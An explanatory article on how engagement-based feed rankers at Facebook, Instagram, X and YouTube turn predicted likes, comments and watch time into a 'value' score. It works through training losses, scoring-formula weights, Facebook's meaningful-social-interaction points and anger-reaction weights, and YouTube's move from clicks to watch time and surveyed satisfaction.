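# What "value" means in engagement-based content ranking, and how it relates to what ranking models are trained on

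## How a feed ranker scores posts, and where "value" enters

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts or videos that a service such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok or X puts together for each user. Early feeds showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Large services have since moved to recommender systems, programs that predict how a person will respond to each item and order the items by those predictions. Twitter and Instagram both made the change in 2016, partly because of the volume of posts. Instagram's users at the time saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, according to a company figure cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023), so the order largely determined which posts people saw.

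Companies describe these systems in terms of value, or near-synonyms such as relevance and interest. Value here means how much a piece of content is worth to the person who sees it. Services can't record that worth, only actions such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and time spent watching. Engineers call these actions engagement signals, and most large feeds rank posts mainly by predictions of them. The method for turning recorded actions into a claim about value is much the same across companies.

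### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

A service cannot run its most accurate model on every post each time someone opens the app, so it ranks posts in stages, starting with gathering candidates. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe this step in the code that X published in March 2023. For each request, the system gathered roughly 1,500 posts, about half from accounts the user followed and the rest from elsewhere. A small, fast model narrowed the selection, and a large neural network scored the posts that remained. *Connected Content Retriever* (2026) describes the model LinkedIn uses for this narrowing step, which scores tens of thousands of candidates per request within a limit of 120 milliseconds. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that only a few hundred candidates remain by the late stage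 of ranking on Instagram.

For each remaining candidate, the large model then simultaneously estimates the probabilities of a like, a reply and a share from this user, and perhaps how many seconds the user will spend on the post. X's network also predicted profile clicks and negative feedback. A formula combines the estimates into one score per post.

Platforms then adjust the scores. If a user often engages with one poster, everything from that poster scores high, so sorting by unadjusted score would fill most of the feed with posts from a few accounts, as Narayanan points out. Platforms therefore spread out posters and topics. They also push down posts that a classifier marks as, for example, probable hate speech, and LinkedIn boosts fresh posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper by academics and platform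 staff, reports that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of extra terms and context-dependent changes to the weights. Finally, the system sorts the candidates by adjusted score and shows the top of the list.

A feed may use more than one scoring formula. LinkedIn's thinning model has its own formula, which combines predictions of clicks, contributions and long viewing, and Instagram scores candidates with a formula at every stage. A post that scores badly on an early formula never reaches the later one, even if it would have scored high there.

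### What the models learn

The predictions come from models that engineers fit to logs. Each row of a log records one showing of one post to one user, together with what the user did. The training objective is the quantity that the fitting procedure makes as small as it can, and for a yes-or-no action the usual choice is cross-entropy:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here N is the number of showings in the training data, and Σ means summing over every showing i. The label yᵢ is 1 if the user took the action at showing i and 0 if not, so only one of the two terms in the bracket counts for any given showing. The model's predicted probability of the action is pᵢ, and log is the natural logarithm. If the model gave a like a probability of 0.10 and the user liked the post, that showing adds −log 0.10, about 2.30, to the sum. If not, it adds −log 0.90, about 0.11.

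The average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 similar showings end in a like. A model that predicts 0.10 for all of them has an average loss of 0.325, while predicting 0.05 gives 0.346 and predicting 0.20 gives 0.362. (If the true rate is q, the expected loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and its derivative is zero exactly where p = q.) For an amount, such as seconds of viewing, a common choice is mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual amounts. *DRanker* (2026), which describes a ranking model for the Disney+ homepage, uses cross-entropy for whether a viewer will engage with a title and mean squared error for how long.

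Neither formula contains a term for value. The accuracy of a model trained to predict replies depends only on whether people reply. If it gives a reply a probability of 0.3 and people reply in three cases out of ten, the prediction is correct, even if all three replies are insults.

The words "weight" and "value" also appear in the training step, which makes this literature easy to misread. *SurvEval* (2026), a paper on the final reordering of an already ranked list, predicts clicks, watch time, likes and shares separately. It multiplies the loss for each action by e^(−s), where s is a learned number that is larger for actions that are harder to predict, and calls the total the "value training objective". These factors control how strongly each prediction task influences training, while other weights control how much a like counts when the system sorts posts.

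### The scoring formula

Those other weights belong to the formula that turns the predictions into a score:

score(c) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(c)

Here, c is a candidate post and k is one of the actions the system predicts. For each action, the system predicts pₖ(c), either a probability or an expected amount, and multiplies it by a weight, wₖ. Unwanted actions, such as hiding the post, get negative weights, and actions the formula omits effectively have a weight of zero.

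Companies often call this formula a value model. Chen and colleagues give it in this form for Instagram Feed, but add that the deployed version also multiplies some groups of terms. They describe it as "a formula, not a learned function", so engineers can add a term through a configuration change and ship or reverse it within hours. Li and Gao likewise separate forecasting how users will react in X's system from the platform's judgement about how much each reaction counts.

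An invented example shows how much depends on that judgement. Post A is a photo with a like probability of 0.10 for this user and an expected viewing time of 20 seconds. Post B is a video with a like probability of 0.04 and an expected viewing time of 45 seconds. (These like probabilities are generous, since Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms.) A like has a weight of 1, and only the weight per second differs between the last two columns.

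| Post | Like probability | Expected seconds | Score at 0.002 per second | Score at 0.004 per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.10 | 20 | 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 | 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18 |
| B | 0.04 | 45 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 | 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.22 |

Raising the weight on viewing time from 0.002 to 0.004 per second moves B ahead of A, though none of the predictions change. The weights set an exchange rate between likes and viewing time. At 0.002 one like is worth 500 seconds of viewing, and at 0.004 it is worth 250. The order flips at 0.0024, where a like is worth about 417 seconds. Better logs or a larger neural network would make the four predictions in the table more accurate, but they could not be used to determine whether a like is worth 250 seconds or 500. Anyone who says that the feed puts the more valuable post first is endorsing one of those rates, along with the earlier decision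 to count likes and seconds.

Adding the weighted predictions together is also a choice. Li and Gao stress that in a weighted sum, enough of one predicted action can always make up for a lack of another, whatever the weights are. A platform could instead require a minimum of some action before counting the others.

Chen and colleagues found that Instagram's like prediction for a post has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's own past rate of liking (0 means no relation and 1 means identical order). Much of the prediction therefore reflects the person's habits and would be similar for any other post. In the invented example, suppose a second viewer likes everything twice as readily, so that the like probabilities are 0.20 for A and 0.08 for B, with the same viewing times as before. At 0.004 per second, where B won for the first viewer, A now wins by 0.28 to 0.26. Yet the second viewer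 may simply tap the button more often, without caring about likes any more than the first does. Meta kept the original prediction, because a habitual liker's likes are still real engagement, and added a term for how far the post exceeds that viewer's usual rate. Someone has to set the weight for this term too.

A badly scaled prediction does the same kind of damage. *DRanker* is trained partly on randomly chosen titles as examples of no engagement, so its output can be used to rank titles but is not a true probability. This is harmless when a service sorts by one prediction alone. In a weighted sum, however, predicted probabilities of a like that were all double their true values would have the same effect as doubling the weight on likes.

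### Four meanings of "what the algorithm optimises"

People who ask what a feed's algorithm optimises may mean any of four things. Different people inside a company set them, using different evidence.

| | What it is | Who sets it | On what evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated purpose | What the company says the feed is for | Executives and communications staff | None required |
| Deciding metric | The measure that settles whether a change to the feed stays | Leadership and product teams | A/B tests |
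| Scoring formula | The signals and weights that turn predictions into one score | Ranking engineers, sometimes with an automatic tuner | Experiments, user surveys, judgement |
| Training objective | The quantity that the fitting procedure minimises | Machine-learning engineers | Logs of what users saw and did |

*How machine learning powers Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm* (Facebook, 2021) gives a typical statement of ranking's purpose, which is to keep feeds from filling up with posts that people find less relevant or interesting, and to stop acquaintances who post a lot from crowding out posts from the people a user is closest to. This aim is reasonable, but it doesn't specify a measurement, so no test result could contradict it as stated.

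Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) report in *Choosing the Right Weights* that employees typically set the weights by hand, using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. Instagram now does much of this work with online Bayesian optimisation, which tries settings on live users and uses the results to choose what to try next. People still choose the target for this search, which Chen and colleagues describe as "a few north-star metrics", so their judgement about what counts enters through those metrics instead of the weights.

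The word "value" can refer to any of the four. In "value model" it refers to the scoring formula, and *SurvEval* uses it for both the weighted sum and the training loss. *OneModel* (2026) reports a 0.15% gain in a metric called LT7 from A/B tests on an Explore feed. Its results table labels LT7 "long-term user value", which is an interpretation of what was measured.

### How companies decide whether a change stays

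An A/B test gives randomly chosen users a changed version of the feed and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The most important measure is often retention, which is whether people come back to the service on later days. Cunningham and colleagues define it as a measure of the active choice to use the platform, with daily active users and the number of sessions (separate visits) as examples. They also distinguish between goals on different time scales. Companies pursue metrics such as daily active users, while teams have goals over six to twelve months, which they check against a holdout group that never received the new features. A decision to launch a single change usually rests on an experiment of one or two weeks.

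Even if a company cares most about retention, it is hard to train ranking models on it. Narayanan explains that there is no good way to connect a decision about one post to whether the user is still around months later. Engagement, by contrast, gives feedback on every post in the feed, so it serves as a measurable proxy for a post's effect on retention, which nobody can measure directly.

There is decent evidence for using predicted engagement as a proxy for retention. At the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper, several platforms reported that users kept on a roughly chronological feed for long periods spent substantially less time on the service and came back less. In 2020 experiments, a semi-chronological feed cut average time spent over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The comparison group in such experiments gets the full production feed, which contains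 much besides predicted engagement, so the results support the feed as a whole more than any one part of it. Retention also doesn't show whether people find the feed worthwhile, because they may return out of habit or because their friends are there.

Platforms may not know which weights best serve retention. According to Cunningham and colleagues, estimating the weights from experiments requires so many large, long tests that a platform can try only a small part of the possible settings. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise, but unmeasured differences between users bias them, and that bias is hard to remove. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on the best way to estimate the weights.

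A single company may also apply different metrics to different changes. Chen and colleagues studied six terms that Meta had added to Instagram's formula. Meta launched three because they increased sessions, which Chen and colleagues treat as the best available proxy for daily active users. It launched another, which predicts whether the viewer will tap "See more" to ask for similar posts, because it raised a measure of interest in posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.63%, even though time spent in the feed fell by 0.118%. One term based on viewing time left sessions flat, but Meta approved it because it gave more room to photos and shorter posts. These effects are small and can fade. Another viewing-time term launched because it raised sessions by 0.066%, but its effect on sessions was no longer detectable after eight weeks in which Meta kept retuning the other weights.

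The result of a test can depend on how long it runs. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that demote low-quality content such as clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month those users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (posts shown). After two years they were less active than other users. A two-week launch test would probably have supported dropping the quality terms. Similarly, Narayanan reports that Facebook found sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

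A/B tests miss some effects no matter how long they run. Narayanan considers a user who is happy with an app but quits because of its effects on other people or on democracy. An A/B test compares two groups and relies on neither group's experience affecting the other's. If a feed harms public life, it harms both groups, so the difference between them can be zero.

Engagement can also fail as a proxy for value during ordinary scrolling. People sometimes act on things they dislike. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) observe in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a user might reply to a post out of anger or watch a video out of temptation. Engagement logs also miss some value. Someone who glances at a notice about a train strike, makes other plans and scrolls on produces the same log entry as someone who did not care. Creators also adapt to the weights, so once a formula gives comments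 a high weight, some will write posts mainly to draw comments.

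## Facebook's News Feed: value as weighted social interactions

Facebook's News Feed, now called Feed, shows what can happen when a formula gives comments a high weight. Engineers published the form of the formula in January 2021 without the weights. That autumn, journalists reported many of the weights from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied.

### The 2021 formula

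Facebook's engineers explained the formula through an imaginary user, Juan. One friend has posted a photo of a dog, another has posted a video of her morning run, and a Page he follows has shared an article about the Milky Way. To decide what goes on top, the engineers wrote, they need to learn which content "carries the highest value for him". They write the value of post i to viewer j at time t as:

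Vᵢⱼₜ = wᵢⱼₜ₁Yᵢⱼₜ₁ + wᵢⱼₜ₂Yᵢⱼₜ₂ + … + wᵢⱼₜₖYᵢⱼₜₖ

Each Y is a predicted response, such as the probability that Juan likes the running video, and each w is its weight. The predictions depend on characteristics of the post and the viewer, such as the post's age, whether it is a photo or video, and how often Juan interacts with the friend who posted it.

The formula is the usual weighted sum, except that the weights also carry the subscripts i, j and t, so a like can count for more with Juan than with someone else. In 2021 the engineers were still researching how to personalise the weights. They wanted to use observational data, reasoning that people with a "higher correlation" for some action gain more value from it. They didn't say what the action should correlate with, but that would be the real measure of value, and the formula doesn't include it.

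Like other large feeds, Facebook's ranks posts in stages, and V determines the order at only one of them. The candidates are all posts from Juan's friends, Groups and Pages since his last login, older posts he never saw, and posts he did see that have since started a conversation among his friends. The average user has more than 1,000 candidate posts a day. After checks for harmful content, a lightweight model cuts the list to about 500, the main models score those with the formula, and a final pass varies the types of content.

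The engineers said V stood for "long-term value" and justified this with surveys. According to *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, a plain-language companion to the engineers' post by Lada, Wang and Yan, Facebook asked people how meaningful they had found an interaction with a friend, or whether a post was worth their time, and gave more weight to the actions that people said were more meaningful. Facebook didn't publish the calculation. One obvious method would be to compare how often people call a post worth their time when they commented on it with how often they do when they only liked it, and to set the two weights accordingly.

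The formula can also include a prediction of survey answers. An undated page in the Transparency Center of Meta (the name of Facebook's parent company since October 2021) lists "how likely you are to find the post worth your time" among the predictions for Feed. A model trained on the answers of people who took the survey estimates what everyone else would have answered. Meta has since made survey answers central to a model for Reels, Facebook's short videos.

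The surveys are better evidence of value than clicks, because people can say in a survey that they regret a click. But asking people whether a post was worth their time measures their judgement at that moment. Calling this long-term value assumes they would still agree months later, and Facebook published no evidence on whether they would.

### Meaningful social interactions

The weights in use by 2021 originated in a 2018 decision. Facebook had earlier drawn a different conclusion from its surveys. Wang and Zhuo (2015), in *Taking into Account More Actions on Videos*, reported that people often found a post meaningful without wanting to like, comment on or share it, and that the company had begun to count viewing time as well.

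In January 2018 Facebook began treating interaction as a sign that a post was meaningful. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about and show those higher. His examples were a friend seeking advice and a news article that prompts a lot of discussion. Posts from friends and family would also rank above public content, and Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

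Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented this as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but said the time would be "more valuable", because research had found passive viewing worse for well-being than interacting with people. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on the leaked documents, reported a second motive. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and original posts by ordinary users had been declining for years. The two motives are compatible, and one employee connected them in a training video by saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

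Facebook then defined meaningful social interaction, or MSI, by assigning points to each type of interaction. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five. A significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points depending on whether the two people were friends, members of the same group or strangers, though Hagey and Horwitz don't say how large the multipliers were.

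With these weights, an action a person rarely takes can still add more to the score than a likelier one. A 1% chance of a significant comment, worth 30 points, adds 0.30, while a 10% chance of a like adds 0.10. The engineers wrote in 2021 that one advantage of the weighted sum was that it automatically gave rare actions a minimal role, since their predicted probability is close to zero, but this does not hold for an action worth 30 points.

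Facebook used some of the weights to change what users did. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article drawn from the same leak, found a pattern of very high weights on new features that Facebook wanted people to adopt. The weight on live video went as high as 600. Until 2020, a comment of a single full stop counted for as much as 15 likes. Neither number is easy to read as an estimate of a post's value to the person who sees it.

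The change mostly worked by Facebook's own measures. In tests from August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily active people mostly improved. According to one memo, users found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down. Facebook kept the points even though users' stated preferences conflicted with the activity measures within months of the launch.

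### What the points rewarded

That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive posts were the ones going viral. A list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments would have been worth 480,000 likes before any multiplier. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial reason to object, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

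Facebook's data scientists had no such reason, but they agreed with him. They flagged his complaint in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" in politics and news. They also concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices, because misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative and attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are self-reports from people who may want to blame Facebook for their own tone, and Hagey and Horwitz cite no experiment that tests the claims. Still, a party that needs reach would probably adapt this way, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and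 India.

The integrity team, which works on the quality and trustworthiness of content, singled out a term called downstream MSI, which raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on or share it. The score was supposed to capture a post's value to Juan, but it partly depended on the expected reactions of people he might never meet. Early tests showed that reducing this term for civic and health topics limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

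Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed to extend it. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing but had set a condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This condition made MSI a metric for deciding what to launch as well as for ranking posts. A fix that worked by reducing heated comment threads would lower MSI and so count as a loss.

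Demotions didn't reliably keep posts from ranking high. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems judged to be bad, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a small number scored as high as a billion, which was enough to keep a post at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

### Lowering the weight on anger

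From 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad or angry) as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing a reaction takes an extra step and so signals a stronger impression, but that impression can be negative. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to tap the angry face to show dislike, although this would make Facebook show similar content more often.

In 2019, company data scientists found angry reactions "much more frequent" on low-quality civic news, toxic civic posts, and misinformation about politics and health. That July, staff proposed cutting the value of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. Managers dropped a worldwide change at the last minute, and a staff member later wrote that caution had taken priority over distinguishing between emotions. One argument for caution, raised by some employees, was that posts that provoke anger may be essential to protest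 movements against corrupt governments.

Merrill and Oremus give these weights, measured in likes:

| When | Angry | Love and sad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

The 2020 cuts followed research showing that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. This is evidence about how reactions affect the person posting, but the formula is meant to measure a post's value to its readers.

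After Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus concluded that there had been no trade-off. They don't report how large the reductions were or how long the measurement ran, and Facebook adjusted other signals in the same round of changes.

The flat activity is less surprising given how few angry reactions there were. A 2020 document put them at 429 million a week, against 11 billion love reactions and 63 billion likes. At 1.5 likes each, they made up less than 1% of the points from likes and reactions just before the final cut. Reason (2021) used the same counts to criticise the Post's framing, quoting commentator Byrne Hobart, who called love about 25 times as important as anger in deciding what people saw. That is a fair description of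 the whole feed, but it doesn't address the data scientists' concern, because posts compete individually and the angry reactions were concentrated on the worst ones. This concentration also explains how removing such a small signal could still reduce harmful content.

### Facebook's reply

Andy Stone, a company spokesman, told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a good reply to anyone who blames the formula for polarisation in general, but it doesn't address the narrower claim in the memos that the formula rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding that point. He said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that the integrity team existed to find and limit this.

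Meta (2021) wrote that December that its aim was "an enjoyable experience that you want to return to", not hours of scrolling. That description is close to a definition of retention, and Meta's internal goals for time spent later became an issue in court. Meta also said that it had no interest in showing hateful or inflammatory content, because advertisers don't want their ads next to it and users say they don't want it, and that hate speech made up about 0.03% of content views. Advertisers do give Meta a real incentive to limit such content, but the hate speech figure covers a much narrower category than the toxicity, misinformation and low-quality news that worried Facebook's researchers.

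### Long-run value as future posts

Likes and comments also affect whether the people who receive them keep posting. Lada, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling*, a paper by Facebook researchers, tried to include this effect. They state the goal as the largest possible value of:

Σᵢ Σₜ Σⱼ βᵗ lᵢₜⱼ(Rᵢₜ)

The letters mean different things here than in the 2021 formula. User i visits in period t and sees a post in position j of the feed. The user's satisfaction with the post, l, lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the ranking R. The discount factor β, also between 0 and 1, makes later satisfaction count for less. Economists call this kind of sum discounted utility.

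The paper illustrates the idea with two viewers, two creators and two periods. Each viewer has time for one post per period. Creator 1 posts only once, regardless of engagement. Creator 2 posts again only if someone engages with the first post. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both viewers get 0.8 from creator 1's post and 0.5 from any post by creator 2, and that the discount factor β is 0.9. Showing both viewers the better post yields 1.6 in the first period and nothing in the second. Showing one of them creator 2's post yields only 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 in the first period, but both viewers then get a new post worth 0.45 to each after discounting, for a total of 2.2. Even the viewer who started with the worse post gets more this way, 0.95 instead of 0.8.

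That last result depends on the numbers. If creator 2's posts are worth only 0.3, the swap still gives a higher total, 1.64 compared with 1.6, but the viewer who takes the worse post ends up with 0.57 instead of 0.8. Lada and colleagues write that users still get their individual maximum of long-run value. The sum they maximise doesn't guarantee this, because it can rise even when one person loses value, as long as others gain more.

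To find out which creators resemble creator 2, the researchers showed the posts of a random 2% of creators to more of their followers. Compared with another random 2%, these creators received 26% more likes and 9% more comments, and they posted 0.19% more. The average creator hardly responded, so the researchers used three models to find the ones who did. The first learned from the boosted group to predict each creator's later output from features such as audience size. The second did the same with the comparison group. The difference between their predictions for a creator is the estimated effect of a boost on that creator, and the third model learned to predict this difference from the features.

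As a check, they split creators by the most important feature. The effect was 1.5% (±1.1) in the high group and 0.11% (±0.17) in the low group. They call the difference statistically significant, and it is, narrowly, if the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. They suggest boosting the two groups in separate experiments as a further check, but don't report doing so.

This experiment measured how much creators posted. It did not ask viewers whether they liked the additional posts, and the model in the paper assumes that people engage with whatever satisfies them. "Long-run user value" therefore means, in practice, that creators supply more posts when they get more engagement. The researchers mention quality as a possible extension. They also give a week as an example of a reasonable period for collecting the data, which is short for a claim about the long run.

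Facebook used such models in two ways. In the first, it gave each creator a score that fed directly into ranking. In the second, described by Lada and colleagues, it used the models to build a goal metric without changing the daily ranking. The metric gives more weight to engagement when it goes to creators who are more responsive to likes. Facebook could then use this metric to judge whether each proposed ranking change was good for users.

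### What Meta discloses now

The points, reaction weights and 2022 experiment relate to past versions of the feed. Meta's newer disclosures list many predictions but give no weights. Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* that no single prediction perfectly measures value, so Meta combines many, some based on behaviour and some on surveys. He also announced 22 "system cards", public descriptions of individual ranking systems.

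The undated page from Meta mentions over 100 prediction models for posts from friends, Groups and Pages, and sorts the main ones into groups by how well they indicate value. The top group includes predictions of clicks, shares and viewing time, and of how likely a user's interactions are to encourage a Page's administrator to share more content that is valuable to that user. This last prediction is close to the idea of the 2022 paper. The worth-your-time prediction is in the second group. A predicted angry reaction, which once counted as much as five likes, now reduces a post's distribution.

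Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* card, updated on June 24, 2026, still describes a light model that selects about 500 posts and a "relevance score" that orders them. The card covers only posts from a user's own connections. Most of the predictions it lists are about behaviour, such as whether the user will scroll past a post, open it in full screen, or follow a link and stay on the other site. The worth-your-time survey isn't listed, but the card includes only some of the significant predictions, so Meta may still use it. The card doesn't show how much the survey counts.

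A separate system ranks posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated the same day, lists predicted viewing time, likes, shares, screenshots and clicks on "Show more". Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking* states that Feed mixes the output of the two systems and adds advertisements.

The cards omit the weights, so readers can't see when Meta changes them. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tried to detect such changes from outside the company, using more than five million posts by 40 news organisations. Reactions to these posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to a comparison set of non-news pages rose. In 2025 reactions to news rose again, especially for low-quality sources. The researchers attribute both the fall and the later rise to Facebook's ranking,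 because the supply of news, the number of Facebook users and public interest in news had not declined over the period. They had counts of reactions but not of the people Facebook showed the posts to.

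## YouTube: from watch time to surveyed satisfaction

Facebook's points rewarded people's responses to one another's posts. YouTube's recommendations don't depend on a network of friends, and its proxies for value have come mostly from viewing. YouTube started with clicks, added watch time (how long people watch) in 2012, and later began asking viewers to rate what they had watched.

### From clicks to watch time

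Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president who had worked on its recommendations for over a decade, recounts their history in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page, which few people used. When it began to personalise recommendations, it treated a click as a strong sign that a video would satisfy the viewer, assuming that people click only on videos they want to watch.

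By 2011 YouTube had found that clicks were a flawed measure of value. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise the match, finds someone in a bedroom talking about it, and tries another. Every failed attempt adds a click, so bad recommendations raise the count. Watch time corrects this. If the fan watches highlights for 20 minutes and match analysis for a few seconds, YouTube infers that the highlights were more valuable.

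At the time, YouTube gave creators a different reason. It wrote in 2012 that people watched over four billion hours a month on the site, but that the average household also watched several hours of television a day, so the service had a lot of growing to do. Meyerson (2012), its head of marketing communications for creators, added that more watching meant "a more engaged audience and more revenue for you". The two reasons are compatible, but increasing watch time directly serves growth, while it serves value only if people spend the most time watching what they value most.

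The change began in March 2012 with Suggested Videos, the recommendations beside a video. YouTube later extended it to search, reporting "less clicking, more watching" in its experiments. Goodrow says views immediately dropped by 20%. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*, a news report on the switch, said that average viewing had risen from 3.39 minutes per video in January to 3.95, but that total time on the site had fallen. These figures are roughly consistent, since 20% fewer views, each 17% longer, would mean about 7% less viewing time, although the two sources may not cover the same period.

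YouTube expected total viewing to rise, and in the longer run it did. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the company said watch time had grown by 50% a year since the change. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of that growth came from the new ranking.

### How the 2016 model learned watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system with two neural networks. One picked a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, and the other scored those candidates. The engineers kept adjusting the scoring formula in response to A/B tests, but it was generally a simple function of expected watch time per showing. The paper explains that ranking by click rate often promotes "clickbait", deceptive videos that people don't finish.

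To estimate watch time, Covington and colleagues modified logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The model outputs the logarithm of the odds of a click, where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Engineers normally fit it with the cross-entropy loss, in which every showing counts equally. Covington and colleagues instead multiplied the loss for each clicked showing by the seconds watched, and left the loss unchanged for showings without a click.

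To see what this does, take N showings that look identical to the model. Suppose k of them led to clicks, and the viewers watched for S seconds in total. Leaving out a constant factor, the loss is:

L = −S log p − (N − k) log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives S/p = (N − k)/(1 − p), so the odds that minimise the loss are:

p/(1 − p) = S/(N − k) = E/(1 − P)

Here E = S/N is the average watch time per showing, counting showings without a click as zero seconds, and P = k/N is the click rate. When P is small, 1/(1 − P) is close to 1, so the odds are approximately E, the expected watch time.

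In the following invented case, each video gets 1,000 showings. The first has real match highlights and the second only promises them.

| Video | Clicks | Seconds per click | Ordinary odds of a click | Odds with watch-time weights | Actual seconds per showing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highlights | 20 | 300 | 20/980 = 0.020 | 6,000/980 = 6.12 | 6 |
| Clickbait | 50 | 40 | 50/950 = 0.053 | 2,000/950 = 2.11 | 2 |

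The clickbait easily wins when the videos are ranked by clicks, but the weights put the highlights ahead by almost three to one. The odds approximate watch time in seconds, with an error of 2% for the highlights and 5% for the clickbait. This error slightly favours videos that get many clicks. For live ranking, the system exponentiates the model's output to get these odds. The usual last step of logistic regression would instead turn odds of 6.12 into a "probability" of 0.86, which is neither the click rate nor a watch time.

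The approximation depends on clicks being rare. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a technical blog post, checks it on simulated data. With a click rate of 0.1%, the model's estimate and the true average were both about 0.058. With a click rate of 50%, the model's estimate was 12.6, twice the true average of 6.3, as the factor 1/(1 − P) predicts.

Covington and colleagues tested the weights on pairs of videos a user had seen on the same page, one clicked and one not. Whenever the model scored the unclicked video higher, they counted the clicked video's watch time as mispredicted. Giving clicked and unclicked showings equal weight raised this error by 4.1%. Because the error is measured in watch time, the result shows that the method predicts watch time well, but it can't show that watch time is a better proxy for value than clicks.

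The engineers wrote that they rarely obtain the "ground truth of user satisfaction". YouTube already had thumbs up and down buttons and surveys, but the engineers trained the first network on completed watches as a substitute, because these were orders of magnitude more plentiful. They also reported that choosing what to predict had an outsized effect on A/B test results and was "more art than science".

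A model can get better at its training objective while producing worse recommendations. In one of their examples, the model has to predict the next video a person will watch, and that person has just searched for Taylor Swift. The best prediction is whatever appears on the search results page. But a homepage that repeats someone's last search performs very poorly, so the engineers withheld the order of past searches from the model. They also used the same number of training examples for each user, to keep a small group of heavy viewers from dominating the loss.

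YouTube made the final decision on each change using A/B tests, which Covington and colleagues say measured click rate, watch time and other forms of engagement. So the training objective, the score and the tests in this system all relied on what people clicked and how long they watched, and none of them would show whether viewers later regretted the time.

### Valued watchtime

Goodrow admits to this kind of regret himself, having stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. To account for such regret, YouTube began measuring "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they consider valuable. YouTube surveys viewers, asking them to rate a video they watched from one to five stars, and counts only videos with four or five stars as valuable. It also asks for reasons, such as whether a highly rated video was inspirational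 or meaningful.

Suppose someone watches random clips for 50 minutes and gives them three stars, then watches a ten-minute cooking tutorial and gives it five. The watch time is 60 minutes, but the valued watchtime is 10 minutes. If a ranking change gets this person to watch the clips for another half hour, watch time rises and valued watchtime stays the same.

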